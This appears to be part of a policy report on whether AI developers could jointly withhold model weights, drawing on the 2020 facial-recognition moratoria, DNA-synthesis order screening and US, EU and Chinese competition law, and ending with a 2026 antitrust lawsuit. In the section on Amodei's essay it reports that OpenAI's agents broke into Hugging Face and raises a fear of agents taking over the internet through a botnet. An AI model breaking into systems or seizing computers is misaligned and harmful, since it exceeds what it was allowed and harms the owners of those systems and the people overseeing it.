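Companies in other industries have also held back products that could do harm. Over four days in June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each announced limits on selling facial recognition software, with no known agreement among them. In 2009, by contrast, five suppliers of synthetic DNA adopted a common procedure for checking orders and refusing some of them.

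### Four days in June 2020

Facial recognition software compares a photograph of a face with others in a collection and suggests a match. On June 8, 2020, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress who had recently introduced a police reform bill and told them that IBM no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software (IBM, 2020). He wrote that the company opposed using any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM would still support existing customers, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

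In 2020, Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. Pisani (2020) reports in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company did not say why it was acting then. Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules," according to a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one year moratorium on police use*. Groups that used Rekognition to find missing children and trafficking victims could continue to do so.

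Microsoft followed on Thursday, when its president, Brad Smith, told a Washington Post event that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed the technology. Microsoft had no US police customers for facial recognition at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

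| Company | What it stopped or ruled out | Until |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Offering general-purpose facial recognition software to anyone new | No end date |
| Amazon | Police use of Rekognition | One year |
| Microsoft | Sales to US police departments | A national law |

The immediate background was the killing of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on May 25 and the protests that followed. Two years earlier, the American Civil Liberties Union had revealed that Amazon was selling the technology to police, and it then led a coalition against the sales (ACLU, 2020). On May 27, Amazon's shareholders voted on proposals about Rekognition and surveillance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*).

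A study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had also found that IBM's facial recognition software had an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women and less than 1% for lighter-skinned men, according to Consumer Reports. This evidence was public well before June 2020, so the protests probably determined the timing. Some advocacy groups thought Amazon's response was too weak and called it a "public relations stunt" (Thorbecke, 2020, *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition*).

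### What became of the pledges

In May 2021, Amazon extended its pause indefinitely (ACLU of Washington, 2021). Congress had not written the rules Amazon was waiting for. The House passed the police reform bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did, and Congress has not passed a general law on police facial recognition since.

Disputes later arose over what the pledges covered. In 2023, The Verge and the journalism group Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that would include face matching for police and immigration officials. IBM said this was consistent with its 2020 decision because it was not selling general-purpose software. In early 2024, FedScoop reported that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition. The Justice Department's description mentioned finding items such as weapons in images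 and video, so the project may not have involved matching faces. In both cases, outsiders had only the company's own wording to judge whether it had kept its pledge.

Police could also buy from specialists that had made no such pledge. Clearview AI, which built its database by collecting billions of photos from the internet, kept selling to police, as did two long-established suppliers, NEC of Japan and Idemia of France. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that US police had used its software for nearly a million searches. The US Government Accountability Office reported the same year that six federal law enforcement agencies had run about 60,000 searches on outside facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022.

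Nobody can tell from these figures how much police would have used facial recognition if the three large companies had kept selling it. The moratoria may have slowed its spread or discouraged some departments from trying it, but they didn't stop departments that wanted it from getting it.

### How parallel restraint works

The June announcements show that firms can restrain themselves in parallel while watching one another closely. Smith pointed to IBM's move when he explained Microsoft's position, according to City AM's *Microsoft trumps Amazon in refusal to sell facial recognition software to police*. Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM* reports that he also thought the three companies' decisions would be less effective unless others did the same. Neither remark is a promise to a competitor. Microsoft's pledge depended on Congress,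 so it would still have applied if Amazon had resumed sales the next day.

Companies that each decide on their own to hold back can act within days because they have no contract to negotiate, and each can choose terms that suit its business. They also face little antitrust risk, since US antitrust law targets agreements between competitors much more than similar decisions made independently.

The three companies had no common terms. IBM left a whole line of business, Amazon paused sales to police, and Microsoft, which was not selling to police, promised not to start. If Amazon had let its pause expire in June 2021, IBM and Microsoft would have had no grounds for complaint. A contract could have fixed that problem, but it would not have bound Clearview, NEC or Idemia unless they signed too.

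Smith warned at the time that if all the responsible companies "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand," the result might not serve the country or Black Americans, according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. He said Congress needed to act to address this problem.

Amazon's pause still outlasted its original term, which suggests that parallel restraint can be fairly durable. The first company to resume sales to police would have attracted most of the criticism. Developers that delay releasing weights might feel similar pressure, but only if the public cared as much about weights as it did about policing in 2020.

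Amazon could also cut off police departments that were already using Rekognition, because the software runs on Amazon's servers. If Amazon had previously published Rekognition's weights, police could have kept running their copies. The moratorium was therefore closer to restricting hosted access than to withholding weights.

### How DNA suppliers came to share a protocol

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. The danger is that someone could order pieces of a virus and assemble them. In 2002, scientists in New York showed that this was possible for poliovirus. In 2006, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the industry responded.

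Seven suppliers formed a consortium that summer to standardize their security practices. They also hoped to influence regulation, partly because a 2004 law had made unauthorized synthesis of smallpox a crime punishable by at least 25 years in prison. The law defined smallpox so broadly that the ban arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccines. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

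In 2009, the industry split over how strict screening should be. A group of German suppliers was finishing a code that required human experts to review suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper than human review but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already screened more thoroughly, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months.

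GeneArt and DNA2.0 then joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009. Its protocol kept the human review. Under the protocol, as later versions have developed it, a member handles an order roughly as follows:

1. The supplier asks for the customer's name and institution and checks them against official lists of restricted parties.
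2. Software compares the sequence with a database of regulated pathogens and with public reference databases.
3. A human expert reviews any worrying match, then accepts the order, investigates the customer further or rejects the order.
4. The supplier keeps records for at least eight years.

Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) sell sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. The IGSC is much closer to a joint withholding agreement than the facial recognition pledges were, because its members are competitors who have committed to common terms for refusing certain sales.

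The suppliers built the IGSC's database partly from lists of dangerous pathogens that governments had already written for other purposes, such as controlling exports. AI developers have no comparable official list of abilities that make a model too dangerous to publish, so they would have to negotiate more of the threshold themselves.

### Members and gaps

The five founders produced 80% of all synthesized genes in 2009, according to the trade publication GEN. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a review of the law, counts 36 companies with about 80% of the global market. *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, a presentation for the supplier Twist Bioscience (Diggans, 2025), gives 40 members from ten countries. These market shares are rough estimates, but they suggest that the share held by outsiders has not shrunk, even though membership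 has grown sevenfold or eightfold.

An invented example shows how much protection this kind of coverage gives. Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen perfectly. An attacker who picks one at random has a 20% chance of getting a dangerous order filled. If the attacker tries up to three suppliers, the chance rises to 53%. However, suppliers can report suspicious orders to the police. If half of all refusals lead to an arrest before the attacker can try again, the chance of success over three attempts falls to 33%.

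An attacker who knows which DNA suppliers don't screen orders will succeed on the first attempt. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio therefore want to keep bad actors uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). They also aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

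Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. Before joining, a supplier has to show that it can screen orders, but the IGSC did not require retesting afterwards, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that some members did not screen consistently when tested with suspicious orders. An agreement on weights would need repeated testing, because a developer's methods and models change much faster than a DNA supplier's product.

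Changes in technology have also made the original protocol less adequate. It focused on gene-length orders, and members were still lowering their minimum length for screening from 200 base pairs, or letters of DNA, to 50. Monrad and colleagues warn that gene-length screening is insufficient by itself because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines to print their own DNA without an outside supplier.

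### From an industry rule to a government one

In 2010, a year after the IGSC's protocol, the US government published broadly similar voluntary screening guidance. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found widespread voluntary compliance. The report also argued that the government could strengthen the incentive to screen by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that do so.

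A 2024 framework adopted that idea, with requirements due to start in April 2025. The next month, President Trump ordered officials to revise it. The White House issued a replacement on November 5, 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the security non-profit NTI sets out the main terms. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 letters with software that a federal standards agency has verified, and report orders that raise concerns.

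The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who violates it can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are much stronger than any the IGSC has. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA, so suppliers have a strong commercial reason to comply.

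But the policy doesn't cover private buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also worries that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back older benchtop machines but doesn't require them to. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the standards agency will have enough money for its new duties.

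Many DNA suppliers want a law that covers the whole market. NTI notes that responsible firms have had to compete with others that skip safeguards, and that major US suppliers have endorsed such a law. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support as one reason the rules gained momentum, but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulators.

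In November 2026, after 17 years of industry screening, the United States still had no law requiring every supplier to screen. Two bills to extend screening to private sales, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, were still before Congress. California's governor had vetoed an earlier state bill, partly because of concern about a patchwork of rules. The European Commission had proposed mandatory checks in December 2025.

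### Applying the DNA model to weights

AI developers could start as DNA suppliers did. Five companies with a large share of the market wrote a common protocol before any government required one, then admitted other companies that could show they met it. The official guidance that followed was similar to what they were already doing. The industry's later support for legislation suggests that developers that withhold weights might welcome a rule that binds their competitors.

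Large buyers such as governments could also support a withholding agreement by declining to use models from developers that break it, much as US policy now steers researchers toward certified DNA suppliers. Developers would then gain less by releasing weights to win adoption. This would have less effect on developers with few government customers, and none on criminals who download the model for free.

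An IGSC member can turn away one suspicious customer and sell to the next, so it keeps nearly all of its legitimate business. A developer that publishes weights can't exclude the people who would misuse them. To screen users, it has to offer hosted access or send the weights privately to approved recipients, who could still leak them. Withholding weights is therefore a much bigger sacrifice for an open-source-first developer than screening is for a DNA supplier.

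Mistakes also have very different consequences for synthetic DNA and model weights. A customer who is refused a dangerous sequence must find another source. If a supplier fills the order by mistake, one customer receives some DNA and still needs the skill to turn it into a working virus. But a single release of weights can supply everyone who wants the model, so an attacker doesn't have to guess which developer will provide it or show anyone identification.

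The IGSC could also improve its protocol gradually, because each stricter version applied from the next order on. A stricter threshold for weights would apply only to future models, and anyone could keep copying models already released under the old threshold.

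## How competition law treats an agreement to withhold

DNA suppliers have followed shared rules for refusing orders since 2009, with no known antitrust challenge. AI developers that agreed to withhold weights would take a larger legal risk, because they would be keeping a product from everyone, including people with no harmful purpose. A US court could rule a written agreement between competitors illegal without considering whether it made anyone safer. European law leaves more room for a safety argument. In both places, a developer that decides on its own to withhold weights faces little antitrust risk.

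### What section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court pointed out that this can't be taken literally, because every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to show that the defendants made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably.

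Competition law can treat a handshake as an agreement, but similar restraint by several developers isn't enough on its own. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit can't proceed on similar behavior alone and must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Even the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow development don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

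Courts sometimes infer an agreement from circumstances. One common sign is that a firm did something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. A company that earns money from hosted access can withhold weights without raising this suspicion. An open-source-first developer that suddenly withholds its best model, just as its rivals do, would find its decision harder to explain. It could protect itself by recording its own safety reasons when it makes the decision.

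Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm in some market. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit, such as a better product or lower prices. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

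Under the per se rule, courts skip this inquiry and don't hear justifications. They use the rule for agreements that almost always harm competition, chiefly those that fix prices, divide markets or limit output.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can also bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust suits, and those who win collect three times what they lost (treble damages). Each party to the agreement is liable for the whole amount. As Felstead notes, a federal decision not to enforce the law doesn't bind the states, so a friendly administration can't remove the risk of a lawsuit.

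### Whether withholding weights limits output

The U.S. Supreme Court's best-known discussion of output limits is in *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs US college sports, barred any member's football team from appearing on television more than six times in two years. Two universities with popular teams sued.

The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason here because colleges can't produce football games without agreeing on some rules. The NCAA still lost, because the trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games if they were free to, and that the limit raised the price networks paid.

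AI developers would struggle to use the football exception, since any of them can publish a model without a rival's help. The Court did make one observation that suits them: a college that alone adopted rules such as not paying athletes might soon be unable to compete, which is much like the collective-action problem over weights. But those rules helped to create a distinct product and gave fans more choice, whereas a withholding agreement takes a choice away.

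Developers might also argue that judges know too little about AI to apply the per se rule. The Court accepted that inexperience is a reason not to extend the rule, but said that limits on price and output are generally suspect enough for the rule to apply in any industry. It added that good motives don't make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

### Hosted access stays on sale, but a free rival disappears

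A better argument for developers is that they haven't really limited output, because hosted access stays on sale. Someone who wants a contract summarised or a program debugged can get the same answers as before. In this respect, withholding weights is much easier to defend than a pause, which stops the product from existing.

For some users, hosted access is a poor substitute for downloadable weights. A hospital may need to keep patient records on its own machines, and a researcher may need to study the model's internal workings. Once weights are public, independent hosts also compete with the developer on price.

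Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens for hosted access, and independent hosts would charge $3 if they had the weights. A customer that uses a billion tokens a month then pays $10,000 instead of $3,000. Over a year, 1,000 such customers together lose $84 million. If they prove that the agreement caused this loss, treble damages come to $252 million.

The customers would have to show that the developer would otherwise have published the weights. If it would have withheld them anyway, the agreement caused the customers no loss. This means that the agreements that do the most for safety, by preventing many releases, also expose their members to the largest claims.

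The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Catalano, Inc. v. Target Sales, Inc.* (1980) suggests how a court might treat an agreement to stop offering a free product. Beer wholesalers had agreed to stop giving retailers interest-free short-term credit. A lower court thought the agreement might help competition by making prices easier to see. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that interest-free credit is a discount, so an agreement to end it is a form of price fixing and illegal per se. A plaintiff could argue that free weights are also a discount, and that developers who agree to stop offering them have agreed on a price above zero.

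The analogy is imperfect because the wholesalers stopped giving credit on all their beer, while a withholding agreement would cover only dangerous models and leave each firm free to set its own prices for hosted access. These differences might be enough to avoid the per se rule.

AI developers could avoid the per se rule and still lose. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to dentists who had agreed not to send x-rays to insurers, which wanted them for checking claims. The Court ruled against the dentists because they had withheld a service that customers wanted, without an offsetting benefit to competition. The dentists said they were protecting the quality of care, but the Court didn't accept that as a justification. AI developers would need to explain how their agreement helps competition, and preventing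 attacks may not count.

### Safety as a defence

National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States is the main reason to doubt a safety defence. The society had 69,000 members and a code of ethics that forbade competitive bidding. If a client insisted on comparing prices before choosing an engineer, members had to withdraw. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work.

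The trial court never examined whether this was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't have to. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition. The justices called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act," which rests on the assumption that competition improves safety along with price and quality. They also worried that an exception would have no clear limit, because cars, drugs, food and many other products can hurt people. An industry that thinks it needs an exemption should ask Congress, which has granted them to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

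The Court held to this view in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), unanimously rejecting the argument that college sports deserve special treatment because they serve social goals beyond competition.

The argument for treating frontier AI differently is serious. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. In the engineers' case, the court assumed that buyers would favor safer offers. A client has good reason to avoid an engineer who designs unsafe bridges. But a terrorist has no reason to prefer a safe model, and the victims have no say in the choice, so competition for downloads doesn't protect them.

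However, a bridge collapse also harms people other than the engineer's customer, and the Court mentioned harm "to the public at large" when it refused to make an exception. AI developers would have to persuade judges that the difference in the scale of harm changes the law, and the decision offers little support for that argument. A footnote in the decision might help them more. It accepts some safety-related limits on how a seller markets a product if these don't harm competition. But its example was a company that restricted sales of its own hair products, and it would be a stretch to apply this to several competitors acting together.

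A safety defence alone would therefore probably fail in the United States. Avoiding agreements that need such a defence is the stronger legal strategy.

### Four ways to coordinate, from safest to riskiest

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe four versions of their scheme for pausing work on dangerous models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* assesses the antitrust risk of each. The table adapts the four versions to agreements to withhold model weights.

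| Version | What developers would do | US antitrust exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | Withhold weights because a law says they must | Very low |
| Voluntary withholding | Each follows its own policy, under public pressure | Low |
| Common auditor | Each separately promises an auditor to withhold a model that fails its tests | Medium to high |
| Contract | Promise one another to test models, report failures and withhold weights | High |

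A company that withholds a model because the law requires it doesn't violate competition law, since it hasn't conspired with anyone. This protection covers only what the law requires. If the law bans the release of models above one threshold and developers agree among themselves on a lower one, the protection doesn't cover their agreement to withhold models that fall between the two.

Voluntary withholding is safe as long as each firm decides alone, as IBM, Amazon and Microsoft apparently did with facial recognition in 2020. But a promise one firm makes alone can still lead to an agreement. OpenAI's charter says that if a responsible competitor gets close to building highly capable AI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* points out that OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but that a rival would presumably have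 to agree to be helped. The two companies might then have an anticompetitive agreement.

The contract is the version closest to a full joint withholding agreement, and it carries the most legal risk. If Alder and Birch, the invented developers from the Seoul example, signed one, each would be promising a direct competitor to keep certain products off the market. A court could therefore treat the contract as a plain output limit and condemn it per se.

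Replacing the contract with separate promises to a common auditor reduces the legal exposure somewhat, because the tests would be objective and neither firm would control the result. In Alaga and Schuett's version, though, one developer's failed test also obliges the others to stop work on similar models, so the firms still restrain one another. An agreement on weights could drop that obligation. If Alder's model failed, only Alder would have to withhold it, and Birch would wait for its own result. This would reduce the exposure further without losing much protection, provided the auditor tests every model before release.

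Having each developer sign a separate agreement with an auditor would not eliminate the antitrust risk. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all of them. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found that they had conspired, without direct evidence that they had made an agreement with one another. If one developer signs with the auditor because it knows a rival is signing too, a plaintiff could argue that they have conspired in the same way. The arrangement would be safer if each firm's promise applied whether or not anyone else signed, but then a firm that fears being the only one to hold back would have no assurance that others will do the same.

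To work, a coordinated pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, a way to check compliance and consequences for cheating. Each of these also helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are, which Felstead describes as the real difficulty with any such pause. If the developers Alder and Birch each put down a deposit that they forfeit for publishing weights, the deposit might deter them from cheating, but it would also be strong evidence of the agreement in court.

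Withholding weights involves slightly less of this trade-off than pausing, because members can detect a public release without inspectors. They would still need shared tests and some penalty for breaches. Leaving everything unwritten would make the agreement harder to prove but also much easier to abandon. If emails about a secret understanding came out later, a jury might doubt that safety was the motive.

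### Rules from a professional or standards body

Developers might get gentler treatment if a professional body made the rule. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper on the website of the Institute for Law & AI, considers a code of ethics for AI engineers, comparable to those of the American Medical Association, that forbids members to build unsafe AI. The paper finds a plausible argument for judging such a code under the rule of reason if it meets three conditions:

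- A professional body issues it.
- It doesn't directly affect prices or output.
- It tries to correct a market failure, such as clients knowing much less than the professionals they hire.

*California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999) offers some support for this. The Supreme Court ruled that a brief look was not enough to condemn the association's restrictions on its members' advertising, partly because patients find it hard to judge dentists' claims.

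The paper acknowledges that its argument might not win in court, and that a code judged under the rule of reason could still be illegal. A rule against releasing weights also fits the conditions less well than a general duty to build AI safely, because it directly limits the supply of a product that would have been free. AI engineers also have no established professional body with the standing of a medical association, and a group that a few companies set up for this purpose would look like those companies acting together.

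Product standards offer a more promising route. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that any agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell some products. Courts still usually apply the rule of reason to safety standards, because good ones can help buyers and competition. A standard could specify how to test a model after fine-tuning and which results make an open release unsafe.

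In that case, however, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with people who would vote against plastic pipes. The Court upheld a judgment against them, stressing that safety standards should rest on expert judgment, with procedures that stop members from using the standards to suppress competing products. If companies that sell hosted access dominated a vote on open weights, they could face the same accusation. The Court also noted that agreeing to enforce a standard attracts closer scrutiny than agreeing on its content. A standards body could therefore publish a threshold fairly safely, but its members would take on more risk if they promised to obey it.

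The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, told US antitrust agencies in 2026 that collaboration between AI firms can promote competition, but it listed output restriction first among the ways collaboration can hurt consumers. So even under a fairly sympathetic test, developers would need to offer some justification for an agreement to withhold weights.

Developers have little official guidance on such agreements. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into such collaboration. Two months later, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reported that the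 Justice Department's antitrust chief was open to "creative solutions" but also wanted to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations."

Uncertainty about competition law may already limit cooperation on safety. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators might be the reason. A withholding agreement would require tests on unreleased models.

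### Article 101 in the European Union

The European Union's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition. It applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects trade in Europe, so it can cover American and Chinese developers with European customers. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, put the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover, and customers can also sue for damages.

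An agreement restricts competition "by object" when it is harmful enough by nature that regulators don't need to prove any effects. Hua and Belfield's examples include limits on output and payments to a competitor for delaying a product. A withholding agreement would probably fall into this category, especially if closed developers paid open ones to join. The duty to notify rivals could be a separate problem, because the examples also include exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. An auditor could reduce this risk by telling only the developer concerned that its model had failed.

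Unlike the US per se rule, a finding that an agreement restricts competition by object doesn't end the case. Article 101(3) exempts an agreement, even one of this kind, if the companies can prove four things:

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
4. Competition survives in a substantial part of the market.

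Developers have a fairly good case on the third condition. They would have to explain why each couldn't achieve the same result alone, which they can do by pointing to the collective-action problem. The fourth also looks manageable as long as members compete to sell hosted access and keep publishing weaker models. The first two are harder, because developers must show that preventing a disaster counts as a benefit to consumers and estimate how large that benefit is.

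### Washing machines and diesel cars

The most encouraging precedent is the European Commission's 1999 approval of an agreement among washing machine manufacturers. Companies that made nearly all the machines sold in Europe agreed, through their trade association CECED, to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that the agreement restricted competition but approved it. It reasoned that buyers would pay more for some machines but recover the money through lower electricity bills. It also estimated that the benefit to society from reduced pollution was more than seven times the extra purchase cost.

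CECED's members did roughly what AI developers would do. They jointly withdrew products that harmed third parties, while continuing to compete on price, features and brand. The main difference is that engineers can measure how much electricity a washing machine uses, but nobody has a reliable figure for how likely a published model is to cause a pandemic.

The Commission's 2023 guidelines also treat benefits to society more narrowly, counting them mainly to the extent that they reach the customers who bear the cost of the agreement. Suppose, for illustration and with invented figures, that withholding a model's weights costs European AI customers €300 million a year in higher prices, and that publishing them would create a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing Europe €1 trillion. The agreement then prevents an expected loss of €1 billion a year. If AI customers would bear half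 that loss, the benefit that counts is €500 million a year, which exceeds the €300 million cost, so the agreement passes.

If there is a 50% chance that an outsider will publish an equally dangerous model anyway, the benefit falls to €250 million and the agreement fails. The legal case for withholding, like its practical value, therefore depends heavily on how many capable developers join.

A second precedent supports the opposite conclusion. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler took part but escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. For about five years, the companies had coordinated the size of the tanks for a cleaning fluid and avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission had never before treated collusion purely about technical development as a cartel. It did not object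 to other joint work, such as a standard filler neck for the tank.

The United States had brought a similar case half a century earlier. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the four main American carmakers and their trade association of agreeing since the 1950s not to compete on pollution controls. They had allegedly shared patents on terms that removed the incentive to get ahead, and coordinated when they would install new devices. The companies settled that year by accepting a consent decree, a court order that banned such agreements without any admission of guilt, so no court ruled on whether the arrangement was illegal.

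AI developers would say they are doing the opposite of the carmakers, who agreed to make their products dirtier than necessary. The distinction is mostly fair, but a badly written withholding agreement could have a similar effect. If it banned every release above a certain capability level, however good the safeguards, members would gain nothing by inventing safeguards that survive fine-tuning, and the agreement would suppress competition on safety. Members could avoid this by testing each model after trying to strip its safeguards, so that a developer with better safeguards could still release its weights.

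European law might also permit such an agreement under *Wouters* (2002), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a bar association's rule fell outside Article 101(1) because it was reasonably necessary for the proper practice of law. Hua and Belfield mention this as an alternative to the Article 101(3) exemption, but note that the rule in that case had a public-law character. The court narrowed the *Wouters* exception in its 2023 judgment on the European Super League, a proposed football competition, when it held that the exception doesn't apply to restrictions by object. Developers would therefore probably have to rely on Article 101(3).

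### Chinese law

China's Anti-Monopoly Law similarly prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit output or to restrict the development of new technology or products. It also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. Fines range from 1% to 10% of the previous year's sales.

Companies can claim an exemption for agreements that serve certain purposes, including common product standards and public interests such as saving energy, protecting the environment and providing disaster relief. They must also show that the agreement won't severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits. The law doesn't mention AI safety, although developers could argue that preventing an attack is a public interest of the same kind. No known published decision applies these rules to AI models, so MiniMax and DeepSeek would have little guidance if they wanted to turn their separate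 delays into an agreement.

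## The 2026 lawsuit over public calls to slow AI

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to improve their models more slowly. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports still call xAI. The plaintiffs' case rests mostly on public statements the companies' leaders made the week before. The suit concerns the pace of development, but executives who publicly endorsed a common rule on releasing weights could face the same kind of claim. The plaintiffs have a fair argument that at least three of the companies coordinated on something. They will find it harder to show that the companies agreed to slow down, and harder still to show that subscribers have lost anything.

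### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on Saturday, September 12. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

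Amodei wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling AI. With today's models, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. These embedded evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
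2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress."
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic's evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He reported in his follow-up essay that they had started work by the end of November.

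The second step raises the antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Huamani quotes Amodei's request that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Officials would not have to join the conversations.

### The replies

Accounts differ on when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, apparently because he replied twice. He first replied on the day of the essay. Constantin places that reply a day later, but the article itself appeared on the evening of September 12. His second reply, on September 14, went further.

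| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei publishes the essay. Musk posts "Dario is right." Altman agrees on the need to "pace the frontier" and promises embedded evaluators at OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, calls the essay the right path forward. |
| September 14 | Altman states that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption. |
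| September 15 | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirms that the company has been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. |
| September 18 | The subscribers sue. |

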